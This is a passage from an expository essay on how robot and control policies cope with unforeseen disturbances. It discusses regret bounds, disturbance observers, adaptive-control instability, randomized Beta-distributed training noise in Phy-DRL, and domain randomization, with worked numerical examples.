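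Those large stands make the forest vulnerable if the pattern of sparks changes. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model and found that the best area for a stand is proportional to the spark probability raised to the power −2/3, so stands are a hundred times larger where sparks are a thousand times rarer. If the climate changes and sparks begin to land evenly, the largest stands become the most likely to burn. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through, whereas one more tree in a random forest hardly matters.

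Carlson and Doyle see the same pattern, robustness to expected disturbances and extreme sensitivity to unexpected ones, in power grids, computer networks and living cells. These comparisons are analogies, and Carlson and Doyle write that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system". It also does not describe real forests well. According to Newman and colleagues, the number of fires above a given size falls off much more steeply with size in the model than in measurements of actual fires.

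The fragility also comes partly from what the planner maximises. When Newman and colleagues gave extra weight to large losses, the optimal design no longer risked the whole forest. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger risk aversion. They conjectured that such designs would also cope better with a changed pattern of sparks, but did not test this. Like the original planner, reinforcement learning usually maximises an average over the disturbances the simulator produces. The forest model therefore gives a reason to suspect that learned policies are similarly fragile to disturbances that were rare or absent in training, but this has to be tested on the policies themselves.

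### Disturbances without a distribution

A controller can learn from each disturbance after it arrives instead of preparing for the worst in advance. This is the idea behind nonstochastic control, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced for linear plants. They assume only that no disturbance is larger than a bound W, so the disturbances need not be random and an adversary may choose them.

Their method relies on the fact that a known plant reveals each push afterwards. For the one-number robot, the state moves from x(k) to x(k) + a(k) + d(k), so

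d(k) = x(k+1) − x(k) − a(k)

The controller adds a weighted sum of recent disturbances to its usual correction, and after every step it shifts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If disturbances tend to repeat from one step to the next, the weight on the latest one moves towards −1, and the controller begins to cancel the next disturbance before it takes effect.

Agarwal and colleagues measure success by regret. After T steps, regret is the controller's total cost minus the total cost of the best fixed linear controller, chosen with full knowledge of all the pushes from a class of controllers that keep the plant stable. They prove that the regret is at most of the order of

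G·W²·√T·log T

where G describes how steeply the cost rises. The important part is √T. Because it grows more slowly than T, the excess cost per step shrinks towards zero. At thirty steps a second, an hour is 108,000 steps, and √T is only 329.

Later work changed the assumptions and the benchmark. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) reduced the growth of regret from √T to logarithmic in a narrower setting. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (2019) dropped the requirement for a known model of the plant. Its controller first experiments to estimate the plant and then acts as if the estimate were correct, which raises the regret to the order of T^(2/3), or about 2,270 over the same hour. *Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) compares its controller with the best steady state that linear feedback plus a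 constant could have reached, and again obtains √T regret.

Regret guarantees are a real advance for handling unknown unknowns because they require neither a probability distribution for the disturbance nor a list of its possible causes. But a controller with low regret can still let the plant exceed its limits.

Regret adds up costs over the whole run, so a controller can have low regret and still fail badly for a short time. Suppose the cost is x² and the controller once lets the robot drift out to 3, when the best fixed controller would have held it near zero. The drift and the return add about 47 to the total cost. That is well within an allowance of 329, even though the robot reached three times its safety limit.

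The comparison can also be too lenient, because a controller can have zero regret and still leave the safety set. If a push of 3 hits a robot that is exactly on its path, every linear feedback controller lets x reach 3, since none has an error to correct until the push lands.

Whether a bound on regret guarantees stability depends on how the designer defines the cost. *Implications of Regret on Stability of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Karapetyan, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2022) studies linear feedback on linear plants and measures regret against the best possible actions in hindsight. It proves that if regret grows no faster than in proportion to time, the plant returns to its target once disturbances stop. The proof requires that large states always have a high cost. Discounting, the common practice of giving later costs less weight, breaks that condition, and the paper constructs a case in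 which an unstable loop has acceptable regret. In the one-number robot with reversed wiring, for example, the error grows by 10% a step, so x² grows by 21%. If each step counts for 0.8 times as much as the one before, the weighted cost shrinks by about 3% a step, and an error that starts at 1 and grows forever has a total cost of only about 31.

Researchers therefore add safety as a separate requirement. *Revisiting Regret Benchmarks in Online Non-Stochastic Control* (2025) lists limits on the state as future work. In *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Schiffer and Janson (2025) study a one-dimensional plant with unknown dynamics. They achieve regret of about √T while keeping the state in a safe region with high probability, and they find that learning is faster when the safety limits affect the best controller. *Rate-Optimal Regret for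 the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic* (2026) proves a similar rate for plants with several dimensions, with limits that hold at every step up to a chosen probability. However, a high-probability guarantee needs a probability model of the disturbances, which is the assumption that nonstochastic control dropped.

### Estimating whatever is pushing

Long before regret bounds, engineers had a more direct way to use prediction errors. A disturbance observer runs a model of the plant alongside the real one and attributes any difference between them to a disturbance. The controller then subtracts the estimated disturbance from its next action. The observer works the same way whether the cause is wind, a heavier load or an error in the model, because it combines all of them into one number. Active disturbance rejection control, a family of methods built on this idea,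 calls that number the "total disturbance".

Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning for Safe Reinforcement*, use an observer that updates its estimate d̂ at fixed intervals of length T:

d̂ = −a / (e^(aT) − 1) · (x̂ − x)

Here x̂ is the predicted state, x is the measured state, and a is a positive constant that sets how strongly the observer corrects its prediction towards the measurement. If the plant has moved further than predicted, x̂ − x is negative and the estimated push is positive. When the interval T is short, the formula gives approximately the prediction error divided by T, which is the steady push that would have caused the error.

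The one-number robot shows how much this can achieve. Let the policy keep its usual correction and also cancel the push it measured one step earlier. The motion becomes

x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + d(k) − d(k−1)

A steady wind of 0.15 now moves the robot to 0.15 in the first step, and then the error dies away. Under the original policy, the error reached 1.5. The controller needs no information about the wind or its possible strength. For arbitrary pushes up to w, the worst-case distance falls from 10w to 2w.

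The observer makes the robot less able to cope with delayed readings. The original policy tolerated readings fifteen steps old. With this observer, readings a single step old make the swings grow by about 5% a step, because the observer treats the effects of its own late corrections as new pushes. A slower observer, which moves its estimate only a tenth of the way towards each new measurement, tolerates six steps of delay. With it, the same wind pushes the robot to 0.58, still inside the limit, before the corrections bring it back.

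In practice, engineers make this choice by setting the observer's bandwidth, which is roughly how quickly it reacts. According to *Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC) Toolbox for MATLAB/Simulink* (2021), the error caused by a changing disturbance is inversely proportional to the bandwidth, but the effect of sensor noise is proportional to the bandwidth raised to the order of the plant. For a second-order plant, such as a mass that a motor pushes into position, doubling the bandwidth halves the error from the disturbance and quadruples the effect of the noise. The toolbox paper suggests starting with an observer five to ten times as fast as the controller. *Novel Active Disturbance Rejection Control Based on Nested Linear Extended State Observers* (2018) adds that a very fast observer makes the motor chatter and can excite vibrations that the model left out. It advises a bandwidth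 above the frequency of the disturbance and below that of the unmodelled dynamics, which requires the designer to know something about both.

An observer can't compensate for a motor that is too weak. If the robot's motor can correct at most 0.12 per step, a wind of 0.15 pushes the robot off by 0.03 a step, even with a perfect estimate of the wind, and the robot passes its limit after one second. The estimate might still be useful as a warning.

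Kalaria and colleagues tested their observer on a model racing car that drove back and forth in a square arena 4.2 metres wide, with a hazard in the middle. The observer fed a safety filter, which overrides actions that would lead to a collision. The car averaged 146.1 safety violations with no filter and 2.60 with the filter and observer. Replacing the observer with a learned correction to the model gave 7.33 violations, and using both still left 2.07. These results don't show how much the observer contributed, because the team did not run the real car with a filter that ignored disturbances. The observer's error bound requires a known limit on how fast the disturbance can change. Kalaria and colleagues also warn that an observer converges slowly when it must correct for a very inaccurate model as well as outside forces.

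### What perfect cancellation requires

The observer in the one-number robot removed a steady wind completely. It could do so because of its internal structure. Written out in full, its policy is

a(k) = a(k−1) − 1.1·x(k) + x(k−1)

When the robot is on its path, both terms in x are zero and the action stays at its last value. The controller can therefore keep producing the constant force needed to counter a constant wind, even when the error is zero.

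This is an instance of the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the mid-1970s. Wonham (2018) states it informally in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, saying that a good controller contains a model of the dynamics that generate the signals it has to track. The same applies to the disturbances it has to cancel. A controller that cancels a steady push must contain something that can generate a steady push, and one that cancels a sway of a certain period needs an oscillator with that period.

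*Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* points out that the theorem needs a condition, because a device whose output is always zero is unaffected by every disturbance but contains no model of any. Francis and Wonham require the cancellation to survive small changes in the plant.

The controller therefore cannot fully cancel a disturbance of unknown form, except by luck. If the wind on the one-number robot strengthens by 0.01 at every step, the observer always lags behind and the robot settles 0.1 from its path. If the wind sways once a second with a strength of 0.1, the robot keeps swinging by about 0.09, compared with 0.45 without the observer. The principle rules out perfect cancellation, but safety rarely requires it. The bound of 2w holds for pushes of any form, as long as they are small enough and the readings arrive on time.

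Engineers who want to cancel a disturbance completely still usually assume that they know its form. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026), which learns controllers for several interacting agents from data, describes a known disturbance generator as standard and leaves completely unknown ones for future work. In nonlinear plants, even a known generator may not be enough. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) proves that for some very simple nonlinear plants, no smooth controller with a finite number of internal states can drive the error to zero and keep doing so when the plant changes slightly.

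### How adaptive controllers went unstable

A controller can also revise its own settings as it learns about the plant. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved several such adaptive controllers stable for plants with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed that the designers knew the plant's relative degree, which describes how directly its output responds to a command.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, argued that no physical plant satisfies this assumption. Every real machine has some fast dynamics that the model leaves out and is subject to small disturbances, such as the 60-hertz hum of American mains electricity. They showed that either can make an adaptive controller unstable.

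In their simulation, the controller used a model of a plant that approaches each new level smoothly, with a time constant of one second. The simulated plant also had two small lags of about a fifteenth of a second each. In the model, raising the feedback gain never makes the system unstable. With the two lags, a short calculation shows that the system becomes unstable above a gain of about 17. The gain started at only 0.65.

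Rohrs and colleagues then set the controller to hold a constant output and added a small sinusoidal disturbance to the measurement. For several minutes the output appeared to have settled, with only a small ripple, but the gain was drifting. Eventually the gain passed the limit and the system became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect more slowly. A sinusoid in the command was enough to destabilise the system within seconds if it was at the one frequency where the lags turned corrective feedback into reinforcement.

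The drift comes from how the controller adjusts its gain. It multiplies the remaining error by the measured output and adds the product to a running total. A persistent disturbance appears in both signals, so their product has a nonzero average and the total keeps growing. Something similar would happen if the one-number robot increased its correction at each step in proportion to x². Random pushes keep x² above zero, so the correction can only rise. With readings ten steps old, the robot is stable at a correction of 0.1 but not at 0.15, which the correction would eventually reach.

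Rohrs and colleagues concluded that nobody could use the existing algorithms with confidence. Their example is a warning about unknown unknowns because the disturbance and the lags were each harmless to a controller with a fixed, moderate gain. The adaptive controller failed because it treated something outside its model as information about the parameters inside it.

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes two kinds of remedy. One was to make the command signal varied enough to identify the parameters despite the disturbance. This property, called persistent excitation, may require shaking a machine that is supposed to hold still. The other was to change the rule that adjusts the parameters, which researchers did in several ways.

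A leakage term, known as sigma-modification, pulls the gain back towards zero. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a simple case in which the original rule is dθ/dt = Γy², where θ is the adapted gain, y the output and Γ the speed of adaptation. Since y² is never negative, θ can never fall. The modified rule is dθ/dt = Γy² − σθ, so θ stops growing once the leakage term σθ equals Γy². The leakage also acts when there is no disturbance, and it can then prevent the error from reaching zero.

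A dead zone instead switches adaptation off when the state is close enough to its target. The version in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Global Practical IOS and Zero Asymptotic Gain* (2023) keeps both the state and the adapted parameter bounded for every bounded disturbance, even when the disturbance's bound isn't known in advance. The state may still leave a given safety set, since a larger disturbance may push it further from the target. The proof concerns disturbances that act through the same channel as the control, so the controller could in principle oppose them directly.

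Projection keeps the parameter within a fixed range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proves that, with a suitable range, the whole system stays bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. The range must be wide enough for the controller to stabilise any plant the designers expect, but narrow enough that the most extreme gain it allows does not destabilise the plant through the unmodelled dynamics. To choose the range, designers therefore need some idea of how large the unmodelled dynamics are, though not an exact description.

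This problem remains when a neural network models the plant. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a broad class of nonlinear plants, provided that the part the model leaves out stays below a threshold. A larger network can approximate the plant more closely and so leave less out, but it may also react more sharply to small input changes, which lowers the threshold.

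## Can random disturbances stand in for unforeseen ones?

If nobody can describe the disturbance that will upset a robot, designers could train it on disturbances with as little pattern as possible and hope that the policy will then cope with others. Cao and colleagues proposed this method, which they called "proactive unknown-unknowns training", in *Physical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of a paper they later retitled *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The method was part of Phy-DRL, a larger design that adds a learned controller to one calculated from a physical model.

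### A curve that changes at every step

The paper's Definition 2.4 uses the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves on a limited interval. The designers fix the interval's lower limit L and upper limit U. At each time step, the computer randomly picks two new positive numbers, α and β, which set the shape of the curve, and then draws the disturbance d from that curve.

The density of the curve is

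p(d | α, β) = Γ(α+β) / (Γ(α)·Γ(β)) · (d − L)^(α−1) · (U − d)^(β−1) / (U − L)^(α+β−1)

This is the standard formula, used here because the one in the 2023 version has a wrong exponent. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Γ and the last denominator only make the total probability equal one, while the two middle factors give the curve its shape.

Suppose L = −1 and U = 1. With α = β = 1, the curve is flat, so all pushes between −1 and 1 are equally likely. With α = β = 5, it peaks at zero and has a standard deviation of 0.3. With α = β = 0.5, the probability is concentrated at the two ends, and half of all pushes are larger than 0.7 in either direction. With α = 20 and β = 1, nearly all pushes are positive, and their average is 0.9.

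Roboticists also use the Beta family for other purposes. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) trains a four-legged robot to ride a skateboard, using a policy that draws its actions from Beta distributions scaled to the robot's action range. The policy keeps α and β above 1 so that each distribution has a single peak.

Cao and colleagues included limits in their definition because no controller can keep a plant safe against disturbances of unlimited size. They made α and β random because they regard unknown unknowns as having almost no historical data and no predictable distribution. The curve changes at every step, so a distribution fitted to the latest disturbance would no longer apply.

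### Many curves can add up to one

The definition doesn't include a rule for choosing α and β, but a simulator needs one. The simplest rule is to choose them by the same random procedure at every step, independently of earlier steps, but then the disturbance has a single fixed distribution after all.

A coin toss is enough to show this. Suppose that heads means α = 1 and β = 2, and tails means α = 2 and β = 1. On the interval from −1 to 1, the two densities are

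- heads: (1 − d)/2, which favours negative pushes
- tails: (1 + d)/2, which favours positive pushes

At every step, the computer tosses a coin to choose between the two sloping curves. Each applies half the time, so the density of the push is the average of the two, a flat curve at 1/2. The pushes are therefore statistically identical to ordinary uniform noise, and an engineer with a complete record of them could not tell which procedure produced them.

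Using more curves doesn't help. If α is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and β is always 11 − α, the computer switches at random among ten curves with different peaks, but their average is again exactly flat.

Other rules for choosing α and β produce other averages, but the same reasoning applies to all of them. If g(α, β) is the probability density with which the computer picks the two numbers, the density of the push is

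p(d) = ∫∫ p(d | α, β) · g(α, β) dα dβ

Statisticians call this a mixture distribution. It does not depend on the time step k, and the draws are independent, so it determines the probability of every sequence of pushes.

The disturbance is therefore a known unknown. The team wrote the rule and can calculate the mixture before training starts, so it knows more about this disturbance than about noise from a bell curve with unknown mean and variance. Someone without access to the code could estimate the mixture from the pushes.

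The policy never learns the current α and β, so it cannot predict the next push. A defender of the method might cite this in reply, but the same is true of uniform noise or the roll of a die. A player who cannot predict the next roll still knows that it will be a whole number from one to six. Similarly, training adjusts the policy's weights to perform well on average over the pushes it receives, which does not require predicting each one.

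### The same pushes in a different order

The mixture matters partly because it does not cover everything that could happen within the limits. For example, independent draws from the interval −1 to 1 practically never produce a constant wind of strength 1, even though that wind stays within the interval.

Suppose the robot whose distance from its path follows x(k+1) = 0.9·x(k) + d(k) is trained with flat noise between −1 and 1. Each push d(k) then has a variance of one third. The variance v of the distance settles where v = 0.81·v + 1/3, which gives x a standard deviation of about 1.3. The spread stays this small because positive and negative pushes keep cancelling each other. A constant push of 1 drives x to 10, which is the worst-case bound for pushes of that size and more than seven standard deviations from the training mean of zero.

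One second of noise would resemble the wind only if thirty pushes in a row were above 0.9, and the chance of that is about one in 10³⁹. Less regular sequences can also push x far, but this is still very rare. In a million steps of training, the chance that x ever gets as far as 9 in either direction is less than one in 5,000.

The difference lies entirely in how each push relates to the ones before it. All the pushes in the following table lie between −1 and 1, and in the first three rows they have the same flat distribution. The last column gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance from the path in the long run:

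| How the pushes arise | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| The computer draws a new push at every step | 1.3 |
| The last push repeats with probability 0.9; otherwise the computer draws a new one | 4.1 |
| The computer draws one push and keeps it for the whole run | 5.8 |
| Every push is 1 | 10 |

Training on independent draws can also produce a policy that handles steady disturbances poorly. Suppose the policy is free to correct the whole error at every step, a(k) = −x(k). The distance then equals the latest push, with a standard deviation of 0.58, and a constant wind of 1 holds the robot at 1. Adding a disturbance observer that cancels the last measured push would remove the error from the wind. Under independent draws, however, the last push does not help predict the next one, so the observer makes the error d(k) − d(k−1), with a standard deviation of 0.82. Training that rewards small errors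 would therefore steer the policy away from the observer. With the repeating pushes in the table's second row, the observer cuts the standard deviation from 0.58 to 0.26, and training would favour it.

A policy can learn such an observer only if it has memory of earlier readings. In the published version of Phy-DRL for a walking robot, the network received only the robot's current deviation from its target, so training on correlated disturbances alone would not have enabled it to recognise a steady wind.

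### What would widen the coverage

The definition doesn't require independent draws, so a team could keep its Beta curves and still produce more varied training. It could hold α and β fixed for a second or more before changing them. If α stays at 20 and β at 1, the average push is 0.9 and x moves towards 9, covering 96% of the distance within a second. Even the mild curve with α = 2 and β = 1, which has an average push of one third, would hold the robot around 3.3. Holding the parameters fixed departs from a definition that changes them at every step, but letting them drift slowly could have a similar effect.

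Another option is to train on pushes that are correlated over time, so that they persist, oscillate or build up gradually. This would cover more disturbances like wind, which tends to keep blowing in the same direction, or a lump of ice on a robot's back, which stays until it melts or falls off. But the team would have to choose how long the pushes persist, and a policy could overfit to that duration too.

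Neither change would cover a fault that alters how the plant responds to its controls. In the one-number robot with its usual correction of one tenth, reversed wiring acts like a push of 0.2·x(k). As long as x stays between −5 and 5, this push is never larger than 1, so its size is not unusual. But it always points away from the path, and the chance of independent flat noise doing that twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

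A full correction is the best policy against the flat noise, but under this fault it doubles the error at every step, while a correction of one tenth increases it by only 10%.

A simulator has to vary the dynamics during training to prepare a policy for changes in them. *SafeMind* (2026) tests a controller for four-legged robots with changes in mass and inertia of up to 15–20%, delays of 5 to 25 milliseconds, pushes of 20 to 50 newtons and abrupt changes of terrain. It also varies errors in the model of the robot's dynamics and ground contact separately from noise in the sensors, terrain and motors. Separating them can show whether a controller that copes with noise also copes with a wrong model.

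Such a programme covers far more than random pushes, but someone still had to think of each disturbance in it. It would not include a delay of 100 milliseconds or a sensor that freezes at its last reading. The working definition of an unknown unknown is a condition outside the team's disturbance family. Everything the team's simulator generates belongs to that family, so the simulator cannot generate an unknown unknown for that team. The phrase "unknown-unknowns training" is therefore a contradiction if taken literally. Training can, however, prepare a policy for conditions whose effects resemble those of the artificial disturbances.

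### What random pushes can still teach

The controller responds to a push's effect, whatever its cause, so training on random pushes gives the policy some practice for any cause with a similar effect. The designers don't have to list the causes, and the simulator needs only a few extra lines of code. Limiting the size of the pushes also prevents the unrealistically large forces that a normal distribution would occasionally produce.

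In the simplest plants, however, the pushes raise the cost of every policy but don't change which policy is best. This is a classical result in control theory for linear plants with quadratic cost and independent disturbances with mean zero. For example, in the one-number robot with cost x², correcting the full error is best with or without pushes, provided that actions add nothing to the cost and the readings arrive on time.

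Noise can still help the learner find that policy. A simulated robot that starts on its path and is never pushed stays at x = 0, so its network is never trained at x = 1. Random pushes move the robot off the path and expose mistakes in its responses. But starting trials in varied states gives some of the same benefit, and Cao and colleagues already did this. Their cart-pole trials, in which a cart balances a hinged pole, began from random states inside the safety set.

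Noise matters more in real plants, because motors have limits and robots can fall. Suppose a car is trained in simulation to drive past a cliff. If nothing ever pushes the car, the highest-scoring route may run along the edge, because it is the shortest. With random pushes, that route sometimes ends in a fall, so the car learns to stay farther from the edge. The extra distance would also protect it against some disturbances the designers never considered, such as a patch of oil or a slightly wrong map. But a margin wide enough for brief pushes may be too narrow for other new disturbances, such as a steady crosswind.

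These reasons support training with varied, bounded noise, but they don't justify redrawing α and β independently at every step, because drawing each step's noise directly from the mixture gives the policy exactly the same practice. More modestly, the method can be read as producing one type of disturbance among many. Later work by Mao and colleagues fits this reading, since they listed the randomized Beta disturbance as one of five unknown unknowns when they tested a different controller on a real robot.

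### What the safety proof assumes

Besides random disturbances, Phy-DRL came with a theorem about safety. Does the theorem fill the gap that those disturbances leave?

Phy-DRL adds two actions together at each step:

a(k) = a_learned(k) + G·s(k)

Here s(k) is the state, measured from its target, and G is a fixed matrix that the designers calculate from the known matrices A and B. The term G·s(k) is ordinary linear feedback, like the correction of one tenth in the one-number robot. It steers the plant roughly the right way from the start of training, and the learned action has to correct for errors in the model.

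The reward depends on a safety envelope, a smooth region inside the safety set. The designers choose a matrix P and define

V(s) = sᵀ·P·s

which combines all the deviations into one number. V is 0 at the target, and the envelope consists of all states where V is at most 1. With two deviations, it is an ellipse that fits inside the rectangle of permitted values. The designers use an optimisation program to find the largest envelope that meets their conditions.

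At each step, the safety part of the reward is a prediction minus an outcome:

r(k) = V_model(k+1) − V(s(k+1))

V_model(k+1) is the value V would have at the next step if the linear model were exact and the learned action were zero. The reward is positive when the plant ends up nearer its target, as measured by V, than the model predicts, and negative when it ends up further away. An optional second part of the reward encourages other goals, such as saving energy.

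The designers also make sure that the model-based feedback would shrink V by a certain factor at every step if the model were right. Call that factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, so that V_model(k+1) is at most λ·V(s(k)). Cao and colleagues prove that a plant that starts inside the envelope never leaves it, provided that

r(k) ≥ λ − 1 at every step

In a short version of the proof, rearranging the reward formula gives the next value of V as V_model(k+1) − r(k), which is at most λ·V(s(k)) + 1 − λ. If V(s(k)) is at most 1, the next value is at most λ + 1 − λ = 1, so the plant is still inside the envelope.

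Suppose the one-number robot has limits of −1 and 1, and let V = x². The model predicts that x shrinks to 0.9·x, so V shrinks to 0.81·V, and we can take λ = 0.82. The condition is then that the reward never falls below −0.18. Suppose the robot is at 0.9 when a wind pushes it by 0.15. The model predicts 0.81, but the robot ends up at 0.96, and the reward is 0.81² − 0.96² = −0.27. The condition fails, although the robot is still within its limits. If the learned action had supplied an extra correction of 0.05, the robot would have reached 0.91 and the reward would have been −0.17, which meets the condition.

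The theorem doesn't assume a probability distribution for the wind or a bound on it. It covers any disturbance, as long as the reward stays above the threshold. If an unforeseen disturbance pushes the plant too far in a single step, the reward drops below the threshold and the theorem no longer applies. We therefore still need to know how the policy will perform under unforeseen conditions.

For the cart-pole system, Cao and colleagues reported that the condition held in the last training episode. This is evidence about the states and disturbances the simulator produced in that episode. They acknowledge that the condition is not yet a practical test, because someone would have to check it throughout the envelope. They also warn that if the linear model is too inaccurate, there may be no policy that keeps the plant inside the envelope. Mao and colleagues, who include two of Phy-DRL's inventors,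 later wrote that its verifiable safety is "only theoretically possible", because it assumes that the sim-to-real gap and the unknown unknowns are manageable.

### What the experiments compared

Measuring how much random disturbances help in practice requires an experiment, because the answer does not follow from the mixture argument or the theorem. The experiment must compare two policies that differ only in whether they trained with the disturbances. The 2023 experiments compared controllers, rewards and networks, but none made this comparison. Their description also does not include adding the randomized Beta disturbances to training or tests.

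The experiments in the published version have the same gap. In the cart-pole task, the controller had to keep the cart within 0.9 of its central position and the pole within 0.8 radians (46 degrees) of upright. The researchers deliberately gave the model-based part a poor model that left out friction and simplified the pole's equations. That part alone failed to stabilise the pole. With the learned part added, the controller kept the system inside the safety envelope after 50,000 training steps, while a purely data-driven policy still could not after 200,000.

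The walking robot, also simulated, faced snow and wet roads at two commanded speeds each:

| Test | Phy-DRL | Model-based part alone | Purely data-driven policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1 m/s | Within safety limits | Left the envelope | Broke safety limits |
| Snow, 0.5 m/s | Within the envelope | Left the envelope | Broke safety limits |
| Wet road, 1.4 m/s backwards | Within safety limits | Left the envelope | Broke safety limits |
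| Wet road, 0.4 m/s backwards | Within the envelope | Within the envelope | Broke safety limits |

The data-driven policy did worst even though it trained for ten million steps and Phy-DRL trained for one million. This is good evidence that the physical model helped. Phy-DRL also did better than its model-based part alone, so the learned part helped too. But the comparison cannot show what random disturbances contribute, because the data-driven policy differed from Phy-DRL in several ways, including its reward and the network that estimated future rewards.

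Cao and colleagues trained otherwise identical versions of Phy-DRL with their own reward and with an older one, which also rewards the learner for progress that the model-based part would have made anyway. A trial ended early when the robot fell, so fewer trials in the same number of training steps mean fewer falls. Over a million steps, one network size averaged 376 trials with the older reward and 351 with the new one, and the other size averaged 409 and 348. A robot that never fell would have completed about 98 trials, so both versions still fell often during training.

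The researchers also compared networks for estimating future rewards. They removed connections that would contradict what they knew about the reward. One resulting network, with 4,636 parameters, earned more reward and trained more steadily than a standard network with 35,585. An even smaller one, with 2,391, did not beat the standard network. They could have tested the random disturbances in the same way, by comparing results with and without them while keeping everything else the same.

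The version of the paper published at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, no longer listed proactive training among its contributions, which were now the combined action, the safety-based reward and the edited networks. "Unknown unknowns" was gone from the title, and the disturbance d was gone from the plant's equation, where the model mismatch depended only on the state and the action. These changes left the original claim without a published test, though they don't prove that the method failed.

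In a later trial, Phy-DRL did not keep a real robot safe. Mao and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator with random delays and random friction, at a commanded speed of 0.6 metres per second, and then ran it on the robot at 0.35. They blamed the failure on the sim-to-real gap and on unknown unknowns that the randomization had not captured. However, they mention only delays and friction in describing the training, so the failure is evidence against the safety of that policy but not against the randomized Beta disturbances.

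A direct test would train three copies of the same controller: one without artificial disturbances, one with Beta draws whose parameters change independently at every step, and one with ordinary noise drawn from the matching mixture. All three would then face disturbances absent from training, such as a steady wind or a weakened motor. If the copy trained without disturbances did worst, random disturbances would have helped. If the mixture argument is right, the other two should perform equally well, apart from chance differences between training runs.

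## Does wider or adversarial training carry over to disturbances left out of it?

Random pushes vary the force on a robot but not its friction, weight or delays. Designers can vary those too, train the policy against an opponent that picks the most damaging values, or search for conditions that make the robot behave in new ways. To test whether such training prepares a policy for unknown unknowns, testers need a held-out disturbance, a kind that never appears in training. Many published robustness tests do not include one.

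### Average, worst case and novelty

Let ξ stand for one complete setting of the simulator, including its masses, friction and delays, and let R(π, ξ) be the total reward that policy π earns there. In domain randomization, designers choose a probability distribution P over settings and look for the policy with the best average:

max over π of E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from P

A policy can do well by this measure and still fail badly in a few settings that P makes rare. Worst-case training replaces the average with a minimum over an uncertainty set U:

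max over π of min over ξ in U of R(π, ξ)

Robust Markov decision processes apply the same idea one step at a time. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In the robust version, designers supply a set U(s, a) of possible probabilities for each state s and action a. The value of a state is then

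V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ·E V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, drawn from p, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The minimum applies separately to every state and action. This makes the equation practical to solve, but it also makes it pessimistic, because the worst case may combine ice at one step with a dry road at the next.

In 2017 Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second neural network applies forces to the robot and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between the two networks. In their simulations, policies trained against these forces also handled changes in mass and friction better.

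Diversity search has a different goal. It describes the behaviour that each setting produces by a list of numbers b(ξ) and gives the setting a novelty score:

N(ξ) = average distance from b(ξ) to the k most similar behaviours found so far

The search keeps the settings with high scores, and the designers retrain on them. Langford and Cheng's Enki does this for image-recognition networks. Engineers still have to choose an adverse condition, such as rain. Enki then looks for varied forms of it, and the engineers can add the resulting images to the training data.

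Automatically generated curricula produce new tasks as the learner improves. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that such curricula give limited help with unfamiliar tasks, and that this help does not extend to new dimensions of variation.

### A small case of transfer

The one-number robot shows how these objectives can lead to different policies. Its policy corrects a share c of the error at each step, but in one simulated trial out of ten, a fault makes the motor deliver three times the intended correction. The loss is the squared error one step after a push of 1, which is (1 − c)² with a working motor and (1 − 3c)² with the faulty one.

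Training on the healthy motor alone gives c = 1. The best average comes from c = 2/3 and the best worst case from c = 1/2. The last three rows of the table are held-out disturbances, each applied with a motor of normal strength:

| | Healthy motor only (c = 1) | Best average (c = 2/3) | Best worst case (c = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy motor, error after one step | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Triple-strength motor | Error doubles at each step | Swings never die out | Error halves at each step |
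| Longest delay it survives | None | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Distance under a steady wind of w | w | 1.5w | 2w |
| Reversed wiring, growth per step | 2 times | 1.67 times | 1.5 times |

The worst-case policy tolerates the longest delay, although its training included no delay. An overly strong motor and a late reading both require gentler corrections, so training for one helps with the other. A steady wind requires stronger corrections, so the worst-case policy's gentler ones double the error. All three policies fail when the wiring is reversed, because only a negative c would work and nothing in training rewarded one.

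In this example, training carries over when the new disturbance requires the same change in behaviour as the disturbances used in training. Designers cannot check whether this is true of a disturbance they have not thought of.

### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known evidence for wide training is *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019). OpenAI's robotics team trained policies entirely in simulation and ran them on a real five-fingered hand.

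An earlier version of the project used parameter ranges that the team set manually. The new method, automatic domain randomization, starts from a single simulator setting based on measurements of the real hand, so each parameter's lower and upper limits are equal at first. The algorithm repeatedly fixes one parameter at one of its limits, draws the others at random and records how well the policy does. It moves that limit outwards by a fixed amount if the average performance there is good enough, and moves it back if performance is too poor.

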